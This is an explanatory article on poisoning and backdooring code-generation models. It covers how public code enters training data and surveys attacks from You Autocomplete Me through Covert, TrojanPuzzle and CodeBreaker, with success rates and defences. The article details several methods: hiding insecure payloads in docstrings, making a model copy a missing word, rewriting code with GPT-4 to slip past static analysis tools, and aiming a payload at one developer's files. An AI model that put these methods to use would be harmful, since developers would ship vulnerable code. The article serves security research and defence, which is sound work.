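# Poisoning code-generation models to suggest insecure or malicious code

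## How code assistants learn from public code, and what poisoning means

A code assistant uses a language model to complete, write or edit code for a developer, who decides what to keep. GitHub introduced Copilot, an early commercial example, in June 2021. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, also edits files, installs packages and runs commands over many steps with little human review. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

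The models behind code assistants learned to program largely from code on the public web, where anyone can add more. In a poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this by planting material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The payload is the output the attacker wants, such as a piece of insecure code, the name of a software package, or a command.

### One unsafe call in a web page

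Flask is a Python framework for building websites. A typical Flask function receives a visitor's request, opens a template (an HTML page with gaps in it) and fills the gaps with values such as the visitor's username. Flask's `render_template()` function opens and fills the template using a template engine called Jinja2, and turns on auto-escaping by default. Auto-escaping is a protection that makes the browser display characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as the angle bracket that opens a tag, as plain text.

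A programmer can also call the engine directly, with `jinja2.Template().render()`. This fills the gaps as before, and the page looks the same for anyone with an ordinary username, but auto-escaping is off. If an attacker puts a script where the username should go, for instance through a link that a victim clicks, the victim's browser runs it as part of the page. The script can then steal the cookies that keep the victim logged in. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, and it is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

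*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used this swap as its worked example, and later papers on poisoning have kept it. Models can write code that is vulnerable to cross-site scripting without being poisoned. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review that now covers 102 studies, found the flaw listed in eleven of the 21 studies that catalogue flaws in model-written code. But the particular call that the swap introduces is rare. Aghakhani and colleagues found it seven times in 18,310 public repositories, so a model is unlikely to suggest it unless someone has trained it to.

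### From a repository to a suggestion

Suppose someone publishes a Flask project that contains the unsafe call. Most commercial developers disclose little about their training data, so the best-documented route from such a project into a model is StarCoder2's. StarCoder2 is a family of code models from BigCode, an open collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of that route. The data dates from 2023, and a commercial laboratory may filter more strictly today, though outsiders cannot check.

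BigCode first collected the latest crawled version of the main branch of every GitHub repository from Software Heritage, a non-profit that crawls and archives public source code. Repository owners, and contributors whose proposed changes a maintainer accepts, therefore decide what the crawler finds. BigCode kept files with permissive licences or no licence, and left out those with commercial or copyleft licences (copyleft licences require derived works to stay open). Publishers choose their own licences, so they also control whether their files pass this filter.

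BigCode then filtered out files with enormous lines, machine-generated files, files with few letters and files full of encoded data. These rules catch junk, so a tidy Flask file would pass them. Another step grouped near-identical files and kept one from each group, preferring repositories with more stars and forks, GitHub's measures of popularity. Outsiders can influence that choice too, because attackers can inflate a repository's popularity figures, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*.

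A malware scanner then removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Such scanners match the signatures of known malware, so they don't detect a web page that is missing a protection. Lozhkov and colleagues list no step that looks for code that is vulnerable but not malicious. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on the previous model, had already warned that its dataset might contain undetected malicious code.

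Attackers can also poison training data through text other than source files. BigCode added GitHub issues, pull requests, Stack Overflow answers and the documentation of popular packages to its training data. Anyone with an account can comment on an issue, and a package's author writes its documentation. The scanner covered issues and pull requests but skipped documentation and Stack Overflow.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the token actually in the file more probable. If the unsafe call follows a Flask function in the data, that call becomes a little more probable after similar functions. BigCode also cut a piece out of the middle of roughly a quarter of the source files and trained the model to restore it from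 the text on both sides, a skill that code editors need to suggest code in the middle of a file. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on its 913 billion distinct tokens about four and a half times. Outsiders can affect this stage only through the data.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, gives attackers another chance to poison the model. The model's developer may do it, or a company that wants a model for its own kind of work, and either may get the extra code from GitHub. Each file has more influence in a small dataset than in a large one. Aghakhani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both carried out their attacks during fine-tuning. Developers of assistants and agents usually add post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and complete tasks, which use additional data.

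When a developer starts writing a Flask function, the editor sends the code around the cursor to the model as a prompt. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the tool samples from them one token at a time. Because sampling is partly random, the same prompt can produce the safe call one time and the unsafe call another. A coding agent's harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its tool calls, also adds other files, documentation and web pages to the prompt. Whoever wrote that material can influence the answer without having touched the training data.

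### Poisoning and its neighbours

The same bad line can thus reach a developer's screen by several routes, which people often lump together.

| | What happens | When the unsafe Flask call appears |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | An attacker plants files that pair ordinary Flask code with the unsafe call | Potentially whenever a developer renders a template |
| Backdoor | An attacker plants files in which the unsafe call goes with a trigger, some particular text or feature of the input | When the developer's code contains the trigger |
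| Insecure habit | Programmers publish careless code with no thought of any model, and a model learns from it | Wherever the careless pattern was common enough to stick |
| Prompt injection | An attacker puts hostile instructions in text that the model reads while it works | While that text is in the input |
| Direct editing of weights | Someone with a copy of the model changes its parameters and passes it on | Under whatever conditions the editor built in |

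The distinction between the first two rows causes the most confusion in the literature. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) define it in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. Both attacks depend on the task, because a sorting routine, for example, doesn't need a template call, but a backdoor also needs a trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues use "trigger context" to mean the task itself, which is any Flask function that renders a template. Under the 2026 definition, their Flask attack is poisoning without a trigger.

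For the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues had security experts read 120 failed attempts by six coding agents to rebuild parts of real software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the public project's original code from memory, including vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced by mistake.

Models also pick up bad examples from the project they are working in. Sun and colleagues asked agents to write a missing piece of a real C or C++ project and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built and withstood the test attack in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42.0% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The experiment involved no attacker and no instructions to do anything unsafe, and the models' training was the same in both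 conditions. Sun and colleagues say an attacker who planted vulnerable examples would exploit the same mechanism, but they did not test this.

Prompt injection also works through the input, but it uses instructions, and against an agent the payload may be a command that the agent runs. Deleting the hostile text ends a prompt injection, whereas a poisoned model keeps the behavior it learned wherever it is used. An attacker can also edit a model's parameters directly, without touching its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhang and others, who put backdoors into text generators this way. The attacker then has to persuade someone to use the altered copy, so this is mainly a concern for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

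It is impossible to tell from a single line of finished code whether poisoning was the cause. An unsafe template call looks the same whether the assistant learned it from an example that an attacker planted or from a programmer's mistake.

### Poison rate, success and false triggers

The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker planted, so it means little without the size of the dataset. In the main experiment of Aghakhani and colleagues, 160 of the 80,000 fine-tuning files were poisoned, a small share at 0.2%. The same 160 files would be about 0.00003% of the 528 million source files behind the largest StarCoder2 model, and poisoning 0.2% of that collection would take more than a million files. The 160 files were sixteen variants each of ten originals. In the plainest version of the attack, the variants were exact copies, which a de-duplication step like BigCode's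 would have reduced to ten files.

Attack success rate is the share of relevant test prompts on which the model produces the payload. It depends heavily on how many tries the experimenter allows. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success on a single try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 50 tries |
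|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

A paper can therefore report a success rate of 40% or 92% for a model that offers the payload once in twenty suggestions. Both figures are correct, but a developer who looks at one suggestion has a 5% chance of seeing the payload.

In practice, repeated suggestions for the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts draw out the payload repeatedly and others never do. The 2024 study by Yan and colleagues shows this by counting both the suggestions that contained the payload and the prompts that produced it at least once. In one run of the simplest attack, the poisoned model made ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts, and 154 of the 400 suggestions (38.5%) contained the payload. If these had been spread evenly across the prompts, almost every prompt would have produced at least one. Only 22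 prompts (55%) did, and they averaged seven out of ten suggestions with the payload.

When an attack works more often on some prompts than on others, the share of prompts with at least one success is always lower than the formula gives for the same average success rate. In Aghakhani and colleagues' results, the plainest attack succeeded on 41.88% of prompts with ten tries and 56.88% with fifty, whereas independent tries with the same chance of success on every prompt would have raised the figure to about 93%. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and nobody can calculate the single-try rate from the share of prompts with at least one success. The researchers also ran each test at three randomness settings and reported the best result, which raises their figures further.

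Backdoor attacks have a third measure, the false-trigger rate, which is how often the payload appears when the trigger is absent. In the run just described, which used a text trigger, the payload appeared in only 3 of 400 suggestions on clean prompts. When Yan and colleagues used a random piece of code as the trigger, one pass over the training data produced the payload in 78 of 400 suggestions on clean prompts, compared with 149 of 400 when the trigger was present. That backdoor would have been hard to hide, since a tester who knew nothing of the trigger would have seen the payload in about one in five suggestions. Two more passes reduced the count on clean prompts to 20 of 400. Poisoning without a trigger has no false-trigger rate, because the attacker wants the payload to appear on every relevant prompt.

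### What unpoisoned models write

A poisoning attack's success rate is meaningful only when compared with how often a clean model produces insecure code. The classic measurement of that baseline is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and others tested GitHub Copilot on programming tasks where a security mistake was possible. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, about 40% of the completions were vulnerable.

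Their own benchmark, from October 2026, has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. Six frontier agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the code both worked and withstood the attack in only 16.4% of tasks for the weakest agent and 25.1% for the strongest, Claude Fable 5. By these figures, over 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable.

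Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% of tasks, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1 points. The models did best on memory errors, which can be prevented with a local check that careful code includes anyway. They almost never withheld data that a response should not reveal, but no description included that requirement.

The two measurements suggest that clean models produce vulnerable code often enough that finding some does not show whether a model has been poisoned. They do not establish that assistants have got worse since 2021, or that three quarters of everyday agent code is open to attack. Wu and colleagues drew most of their tasks from a pool they had ranked by difficulty, favouring flaws whose repair touched many lines in large projects. Pearce and others also chose situations where things could go wrong. Basic and Giaretta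 decline to compare vulnerability rates across studies because the tasks, datasets and test methods differ too much.

The useful baseline is how often a model without the poison produces the same payload on the same prompts. Aghakhani and colleagues measured this for four flaws before their attack. The clean model never produced the unsafe Flask call, even in fifty tries per prompt. For path traversal, a flaw that lets an outsider read files beyond the intended folder, it produced the attacker's chosen code on 12.5% of prompts within ten tries. Averaged over the four flaws, the clean model's rate at ten tries was 3.75%, compared with 41.88% for the simplest attack. The comparison is slightly loose because the clean model had not gone through the same fine-tuning as the poisoned one. A model fine-tuned on the same files without the poison would have been a stricter control.

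## 2020–2022: The first attacks on code completion

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021), in *You Autocomplete Me*, were the first to show that an outsider could make a code completer recommend insecure code. A preprint appeared in 2020, a year before GitHub introduced Copilot. Completers then offered only a short ranked list of ways to continue the line, often just the next word, with a probability beside each option. Schuster and colleagues call this probability the model's confidence, and they measured how much of it the insecure option received and how often that option came first. Because the tool ranks its options instead of sampling one, the number of tries per prompt doesn't affect these results.

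### Two completers and three bad choices

One of the two attacked models was Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio IntelliCode extension. Pythia is a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads its input one element at a time. It reads code as a syntax tree, which leaves out comments, and predicts only attributes, such as `listdir` in `os.listdir`. The other model used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. It reads a file as plain text, including comments, and can predict any token. Deep TabNine, a popular commercial code-completion tool, had the same architecture.

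The researchers trained their own versions of the two products on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub instead of attacking the products themselves. Before poisoning, the attribute the programmer had written was among the top five suggestions 92.7% of the time for GPT-2 and 88.5% for Pythia.

Each payload was a mistake that programmers already make when they choose a security setting. The first involved AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in small blocks. The programmer has to choose a mode, which determines how the cipher treats a message longer than one block. The naive mode, ECB, encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks of the message produce identical blocks of ciphertext. Anyone who intercepts the data can see, without knowing the key, which parts repeat.

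Another payload was version 3 of SSL, an obsolete protocol for encrypting a connection between two computers. A known attack on it lets someone positioned between a browser and a server steal login credentials. Python's names for the secure and insecure options are easy to confuse because they differ by one character. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` selects the insecure protocol. `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common choice at the time, selects the newer TLS protocol and excludes SSL version 3, despite its name.

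The last payload concerned password-based encryption, in which a program turns a password into a key by running a hash function many times. A thief who has the encrypted data can guess passwords, but has to repeat the whole computation for every guess. The guidance the researchers cite recommends at least 1,000 iterations. If a developer accepts a suggestion of one iteration, each guess takes about a thousandth as much computation.

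### Planting files or retraining the model

To make poisoned files, the attacker searches public code for lines where programmers choose, for example, an encryption mode. The attacker changes the choice to an insecure one and puts the altered lines into ordinary Python files. The files must be valid Python, since a file with syntax errors would be easy to spot, but they don't have to work because nobody runs the training data.

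An attacker with no access to the model publishes poisoned files where the code completer's developers will collect them. Schuster and colleagues call this data poisoning. These developers usually picked popular repositories for training data, and about 600 stars were enough to put a project among GitHub's top 5,000 in Python. Several websites claimed to sell stars.

In the attack called model poisoning, the attacker already has access to the model and fine-tunes it on the poisoned files. The attacker could be someone who controls an editor plugin or a training server, or an outside firm that trains the model. The attacker could also put malicious code directly into the plugin, but other developers may notice it if the plugin is open source. Changed weights are harder to notice because developers review code line by line but typically don't track the history of a model's parameters.

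Most of the attacks used 800 files with the insecure choice and up to 1,600 supporting files, which kept the model's other suggestions normal. The largest set had 6,000 files, half of them with the insecure choice, and was for planting files that would affect only one project's developers. The researchers give file counts but no poison rate. Judging by the projects they held back for testing, their training data contained about 200,000 files, so 800 files would be roughly 0.4% and 6,000 roughly 3%. In the tests of planted files, each model trained on the poison for several attacks at once, so the total amount of poison was larger.

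### Aiming at one developer or organisation

Files from the same source often share text that is rare elsewhere, such as a company's copyright notice, a developer's email address, or an import of an in-house module. Schuster and colleagues used such text to give the bad suggestion to only one victim.

The attacker collects the target's existing files and lists features near the top of each, because these completers use only the code before the cursor. The features are names and short runs of lines. The attacker then discards any feature that also appears in a random sample of other people's files, picks the one that appears in the most target files, and adds more to cover the remaining files.

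One to three features were enough to identify files from most of the tested repositories. Two module names identified 77% of the files in vj4, a platform for programming contests. A line with the author's email address identified 92% of the files in Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning library. In basicRAT, a remote-control program written for research, the feature was a formatting pattern in which a standard line about text encoding was followed by a blank line and an empty comment.

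In the poisoned files, the encryption call uses ECB if the file contains one of the target's features and a secure mode if it doesn't. After training on these files, the model recommends ECB when one of those features appears earlier in the file, and otherwise recommends the secure mode.

By the definition Yan, Arora and colleagues gave in 2026, this is a backdoor whose trigger is text in the victim's own files. Schuster and colleagues rejected the term "backdoor" in their conference talk because their attacker never has to alter the model's input. The victim supplies the trigger by working on the project as usual, and someone who tests the completer on other code is unlikely to see the payload.

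Not every project can be identified well by a few features. In a sample of more than 200 repositories, three features covered over half of the files in about 60% of the repositories, or in 50% when comments were excluded, as they were for Pythia. The researchers attacked only projects that a few features identified well. They also tested the attack on the same files they had taken the features from, whereas a real attacker would need the victim's future files to resemble the old ones.

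### What the poisoned models suggested

For the attack on all users, the researchers inserted lines that needed a security setting into 1,500 real files and asked the model to complete them. The table gives GPT-2's average confidence in the insecure option and, in brackets, the share of files in which it ranked that option first.

| Insecure option | Clean model | Fine-tuned on poisoned files | Trained on data with planted files |
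|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 7.8% (0.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 88.2% (100.0%) |
| SSL version 3 | 21.4% (2.2%) | 91.5% (93.0%) | 60.9% (90.5%) |
| Too few iterations | 8.0% (0.6%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 24.5% (77.4%) |

Planting files worked nearly as well as fine-tuning for the two options that are names. For the iteration count, it raised the model's confidence in the insecure number to only 24.5%, but that number still came first in most files because the remaining probability was spread over many others. The clean model already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, so the attack only moved it up to first place.

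Results on Pythia were less consistent. Fine-tuning raised the model's confidence in SSL version 3 from 0.0% to 87.6%, and planted files raised it to 36.9%. Its confidence in ECB stayed below 1% with either method.

For the attack on a single project, the next table compares how often GPT-2 ranked the insecure option first in the victim's files and in everyone else's. The clean model did so in under 4% of files in every case.

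| Insecure option | Fine-tuned: victim's files | Fine-tuned: other files | Planted files: victim's files | Planted files: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSL version 3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few iterations | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

Fine-tuning confined the payload to the victim almost perfectly. It also made suggestions to other developers safer. Outside the targeted projects, the average confidence in SSL version 3 fell from 21.5% to 1.4%, because the poisoned files had also taught the model to choose securely when the features were absent. With planted files, developers with no connection to the target saw the insecure option first in about a quarter of files. Pythia's SSL result was much better for the attacker, with 96.7% in the victims' files and 11.7% elsewhere. But each figure for planted files comes from only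 three projects, so there is only weak evidence that this attack, which needs no access to the model, can be aimed precisely.

Inserting lines at random places in a file is a somewhat artificial test, so GPT-2, poisoned through fine-tuning, was also tested on three real projects that already contained a choice of encryption mode or protocol. In basicRAT, the clean model's confidence was 91.7% for the secure mode CBC and 3.8% for ECB, while the poisoned model's confidence in ECB was 100.0%. Confidence in ECB also rose from 3.8% to 100.0% in NetEase, a music downloader. In Remi, a library for building web interfaces, confidence in SSL version 3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%.

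These attacks did little harm to ordinary accuracy. GPT-2 models trained on data with planted files included the right attribute in their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model, and Pythia's figures were also unchanged or slightly better. Fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and at most by two.

The attacks also did some local damage that the overall benchmark score does not show. Planted files reduced the average accuracy of the models' first suggestions for other attributes of the SSL library from 41% to 29%. In the attack that used planted files to make GPT-2 suggest ECB to one project, the same measure for the encryption library fell from 21% to zero. The published defences that the researchers tried were largely ineffective.

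### Backdoors in models that summarise, classify and search code

Other researchers were meanwhile poisoning models that read code instead of writing it. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) attacked models that predict the name of a method (a function belonging to a class) from its body. Their trigger was dead code, a few lines that never run, such as an error message behind a condition that can't be true. When 1% of the training data carried the trigger and a name the attacker chose, the poisoned models predicted that name for 93.6% to 99.9% of test methods with the trigger. The range covers two model designs, two programming languages (Java and Python) and two ways of writing the trigger.

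Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's main contribution was a trigger with no fixed text. Dead code generated at random from a small grammar worked almost as well as one repeated snippet, so a filter can't rely on finding a single string. Compilers can't reliably remove such code either. They point out that a leading industrial compiler fails to detect that sin(*x*) < −2 is always false.

They also found that a payload was much harder to plant when it depended on the right answer, in this case the correct name with "new" in front of it. With 10% poison, this payload succeeded on 59.0% to 69.8% of Java methods and on fewer than 18% of Python methods.

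In both experiments, the attacker has to put the trigger into the code that the model examines. This is realistic for malware classifiers, because the attacker writes the program being classified. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied that case in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Planting a trigger is less realistic for code completion, where the victim writes the input, so Schuster and colleagues needed triggers that the victim's files already contained.

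Code search can be attacked differently, because it returns existing code that the attacker may have written. The user types a description in plain language, and the model ranks stored snippets by how well they match. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added dead code to training snippets whose descriptions contained the common word "file", and the model learned to associate the word with the dead code. An attacker can then add the same dead code to a vulnerable snippet to make it rank higher in searches about files.

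The researchers started with snippets halfway down the ranking. In a search system built on a recurrent network, poisoning moved them to the top 4.43% on average, and 73% of them reached the first five results. The same snippets dropped towards the bottom in searches without the word "file", so the trigger required both a word in the user's search and dead code from the attacker.

These figures come from the conditions most favourable to the attacker. Every training example with "file" in its description, about 6% of the dataset, carried the dead code, and an outsider has no way to alter other people's repositories like that. When a quarter of those examples carried it, only 0.3% of the snippets reached the first five results. The recurrent network was also a poor search tool before the attack, scoring 0.19 on a measure that equals 1 when the right snippet always comes first. CodeBERT, which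 was pretrained on a large body of code, scored 0.93. The full attack on CodeBERT moved the snippets only to the top 29%, with none in the first five.

API recommender systems, which are related to code completion tools, suggest which library functions to call. Nguyen, Di Sipio and Di Rocco (2021) tested three of them in *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* and found that malicious training data could affect all three.

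### Insecure code in plain sight

Schuster and colleagues planted files that contained the insecure choice as ordinary code, in the same form that the model was meant to suggest. They acknowledged that a defender who knew the payload could look for training files that mention it many times. The defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's plan in detail, because static analysis tools, which search code for known flaws without running it, already have rules for many common mistakes.

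Aghakhani and colleagues showed that this made the attack easy to detect. They re-created it with the unsafe Flask call as the payload, and a single rule from the public collection of Semgrep, a static analysis tool, found every poisoned file.

Such a rule also removes non-malicious code with the same flaw, but the model's developer may lose little training data. Only 2% of the repositories in Schuster and colleagues' training data contained code that set an AES mode, so dropping every file that used ECB would have left nearly all of the data. To get past this kind of filter, Aghakhani and colleagues moved the insecure code into comments and documentation strings, which static analysis tools typically ignore.

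## 2023–2024: Poison built to pass static analysis

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups built poison that gets past static analysis. A static analysis tool can find openly planted flaws by splitting a source file into its grammatical parts, such as function calls and their arguments, and comparing them with a list of known mistakes. Improta (2024), in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, still called static analysis a valid way to detect poisoned code and suggested excluding snippets with known vulnerabilities.

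### What a static analysis tool reads

In 2024, Yan and colleagues examined Semgrep's rules for 247 vulnerabilities and found three kinds. Some match text, such as the name of the outdated hash function MD5. Others check a fixed value, such as the setting that turns on a web framework's debug mode. The rest follow data through the program. For example, the rule for the unsafe Flask call traces the object that fills the template back to the Jinja2 library.

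None of these rules normally applies to comments or docstrings. A docstring is text inside a Python file that describes a function or the whole file. It makes sense for a security tool to skip such text because it does nothing when the program runs, but a language model learns from it just as it learns from the code.

Static analysis also covers only flaws that someone has written a rule for. Of fifteen common Python flaws in one of the 2024 tests, Bandit had no rule for five, Snyk Code for three and SonarCloud for two. Some payloads are not flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to suggest the company's libraries instead of a rival's. The resulting code may be secure, in which case a security scanner has nothing to flag.

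In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) raise the more practical objection that scanning a large dataset takes too long and that the tools need complete programs, while training sets often contain fragments. The point about fragments is convincing for datasets of short snippets, such as their own, but matters less for collections of whole files, where the Semgrep rule worked. As for time, BigCode's malware scan of the StarCoder2 data shows that simple checks are possible on a very large dataset, though rules that follow data through a program need more computation.

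### Covert: insecure code inside a docstring

Aghakhani and colleagues named their first attack Covert. It uses the same vulnerable files as the open attack, in which the payload is ordinary code, but puts each entire file inside a docstring. If the docstring held only the unsafe call, the model would learn to suggest it in docstrings, where it is harmless. Including the code before the call teaches the model that the call follows a certain kind of Flask code, so the model suggests it when a developer writes real Flask code.

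The researchers tested the attack on CodeGen, a family of code models from the software company Salesforce. They fine-tuned a version with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned, and then gave it 40 unseen prompts for each of four flaws. The flaws were cross-site scripting, path traversal, SQL injection, and unsafe loading of YAML, a format for configuration files. In SQL injection, text from a visitor becomes part of a database command. Unsafe YAML loading can let an attacker run commands.

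In this experiment, hiding the payload from static analysis reduced the attack's success rate only slightly. With ten tries per prompt, Covert produced the payload on 41.25% of prompts, less than one percentage point below the open attack. With fifty tries, it reached 54.58%, about two points below.

Covert did worse when Yan and colleagues re-created it with a text trigger. For the unsafe Flask call, only 25 of 400 suggestions contained the payload after one pass over the training data, compared with 154 for the open attack. Covert did much better with a payload that turns off certificate validation, the check that a program is connected to the intended server. An average of 134 of 400 suggestions contained that payload, compared with about 157 for the open attack.

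The difference may be because programmers often turn off certificate validation but very rarely call Jinja2 directly. In the pool that supplied the clean training files, 471 of the 4,124 files with the relevant kind of web request had validation turned off, but only 10 files contained the unsafe template call. Aghakhani and colleagues also found the Flask payload the hardest of their four and attributed this to its rarity. Covert may work best when the payload already appears in ordinary code the model was trained on, so that the poison only has to make the model suggest it more often.

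A defender can stop Covert in two simple ways. One is to search the full text of every file, including docstrings, for the insecure call, which requires knowing which call to look for. The other is to delete all comments and docstrings before training. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it removes comments that help a model connect English descriptions with code.

### TrojanPuzzle: the missing word

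TrojanPuzzle, which the same researchers presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, defeats the text search by always leaving one word of the payload out of the poison. The model learns to fill in that word by copying it from elsewhere in the developer's file.

In an invented example, an attacker wants a model to write `toolkit.florp()`, but a filter deletes every training file that contains this call. Programmers who use the toolkit usually import something called `florp_page` near the top of their files anyway. The attacker publishes many similar files, each with a different nonsense word in place of "florp".

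| File | Name in the import line | Call further down |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | `zindle_page` | `toolkit.zindle()` |
| Poisoned file | `marvo_page` | `toolkit.marvo()` |
| Poisoned file | `quispet_page` | `toolkit.quispet()` |
| Developer's file | `florp_page` | `toolkit.florp()`, suggested by the model |

The nonsense word changes from file to file, so memorising one doesn't help the model predict the call in the next file. The model can predict the call reliably only by copying the word from the import line. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, are good at this because their attention mechanism lets them use any earlier part of the input when they predict the next token. When a developer's file has "florp" in the import line, the model copies it to complete a call that appeared nowhere in the poison.

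In the Flask attack, the missing word is "render", which is part of `render_template`, the name of Flask's safe function. Of 1,345 files that used this function, 1,319 (98%) had an import line containing the word, so the attacker doesn't have to get anything unusual into the victim's code. The researchers made sixteen copies of each of ten original files, put a different random word in each copy, and placed everything in docstrings, as in Covert.

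The extra stealth made the attack clearly less effective. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the model produced the payload at least once, averaged over the four flaws and over tests after one, two and three passes. Each run used the same 160 poisoned files per flaw.

| Model and fine-tuning set | Tries per prompt | Open attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
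| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

With ten tries, TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often as the open attack, and with fifty, about two thirds as often. Even so, 20.42% is well above the clean model's 3.75% with ten tries. The researchers think the attack does worse because copying a word into the right place is harder to learn than repeating a fixed call.

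Doubling the amount of clean data halved the poison rate to 0.1%. This made no real difference to TrojanPuzzle's success rate but lowered those of the other two attacks by about six percentage points. For path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's best result with ten tries was 55% with both 80,000 and 240,000 files. The researchers note that large language models can memorise rare examples, so the number of poisoned files may matter more than their share of the data. However, the largest set tested was only three times the size of the smallest.

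Training for longer did not strengthen the attacks. On path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's success rate with ten tries fell from 52.5% after two passes over the data to 17.5% after ten, and Covert's fell from 77.5% to 50%. The researchers had expected the opposite, because image classifiers in earlier studies learned poisoned data more thoroughly the longer they trained.

Like those of Schuster and colleagues, the attacks could also target one developer. For path traversal, the researchers added a line with a particular author's email address to every poisoned file and also included the unaltered originals. After three training passes and with fifty tries per prompt, TrojanPuzzle produced the payload on 45% of prompts that contained this line, compared with 70% for Covert and 75% for the open attack.

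Unlike the other attacks, TrojanPuzzle requires part of the payload to occur naturally in the victim's code. For SQL injection, that part was a pair of quotation marks, which only 93 of 249 relevant files contained. The conference's reviewers noted that the attack does not work for arbitrary vulnerabilities, and asked for an example with improper input validation, a broad and common type of flaw. The researchers replied that they had found no suitable real code to test on, and that an attacker could write artificial examples instead. The reviewers also considered the success rate low enough to limit the attack's practical use.

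Defenders who know the payload can search for the part that remains visible. De-duplication would also remove most of the variation from which the model learns to copy, since the sixteen copies of each file are nearly identical. The researchers argue that an attacker could make the copies less alike, but they did not test this.

### Effects on ordinary performance

A developer might become suspicious if poisoning made a model noticeably worse at programming. Aghakhani and colleagues checked for this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen code (lower is better). After one pass over the fine-tuning data, the poisoned models scored between 4.15 and 4.23 and a model fine-tuned on clean data scored 4.21, so perplexity would not have revealed the poisoning.

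The evaluation also used HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests. After three passes, the poisoned 350-million-parameter models solved an average of 14.63% of the problems within fifty tries. The model fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.68%, or about five more problems, and the original model without fine-tuning solved 14.59%.

On the larger model the order was reversed. The poisoned versions solved 34.3% to 34.8% of the problems, while the clean version solved 31.7%. The researchers credit the larger model's capacity to absorb the poison without losing skill, but this doesn't explain why the poisoned versions did better. Differences of a few problems in both directions could be chance, and a developer would need a clean version of the same model to notice them.

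### CodeBreaker: the same flaw in a different form

Covert and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload only until the model suggests it. The developer then receives the unsafe call as ordinary code, where the scanner that overlooked it in a docstring can find it. Yan and colleagues designed CodeBreaker, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, to evade scanners both in the training data and in the model's suggestions. It doesn't depend on comments, so deleting them from the training data doesn't stop the attack.

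CodeBreaker puts the payload back into working code but changes how it is written. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite vulnerable code so that it still does the same thing but no longer matches the patterns that scanners look for. It then runs the results through scanners and favours versions that pass with little change to the code's structure. A model trained on such files learns to suggest the rewritten form.

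The rewriting exploits a basic limit of static analysis, which is that each rule recognises only some of the many ways to code the same behaviour. The researchers tested this with fifty rewritten versions of each of fifteen flaws.

| Static analysis tool | Used to select the rewritten versions? | Versions that the tool missed, depending on the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Yes | 100% |
| Bandit | Yes | 100% where it had a rule |
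| Snyk Code | Yes | 100% where it had a rule |
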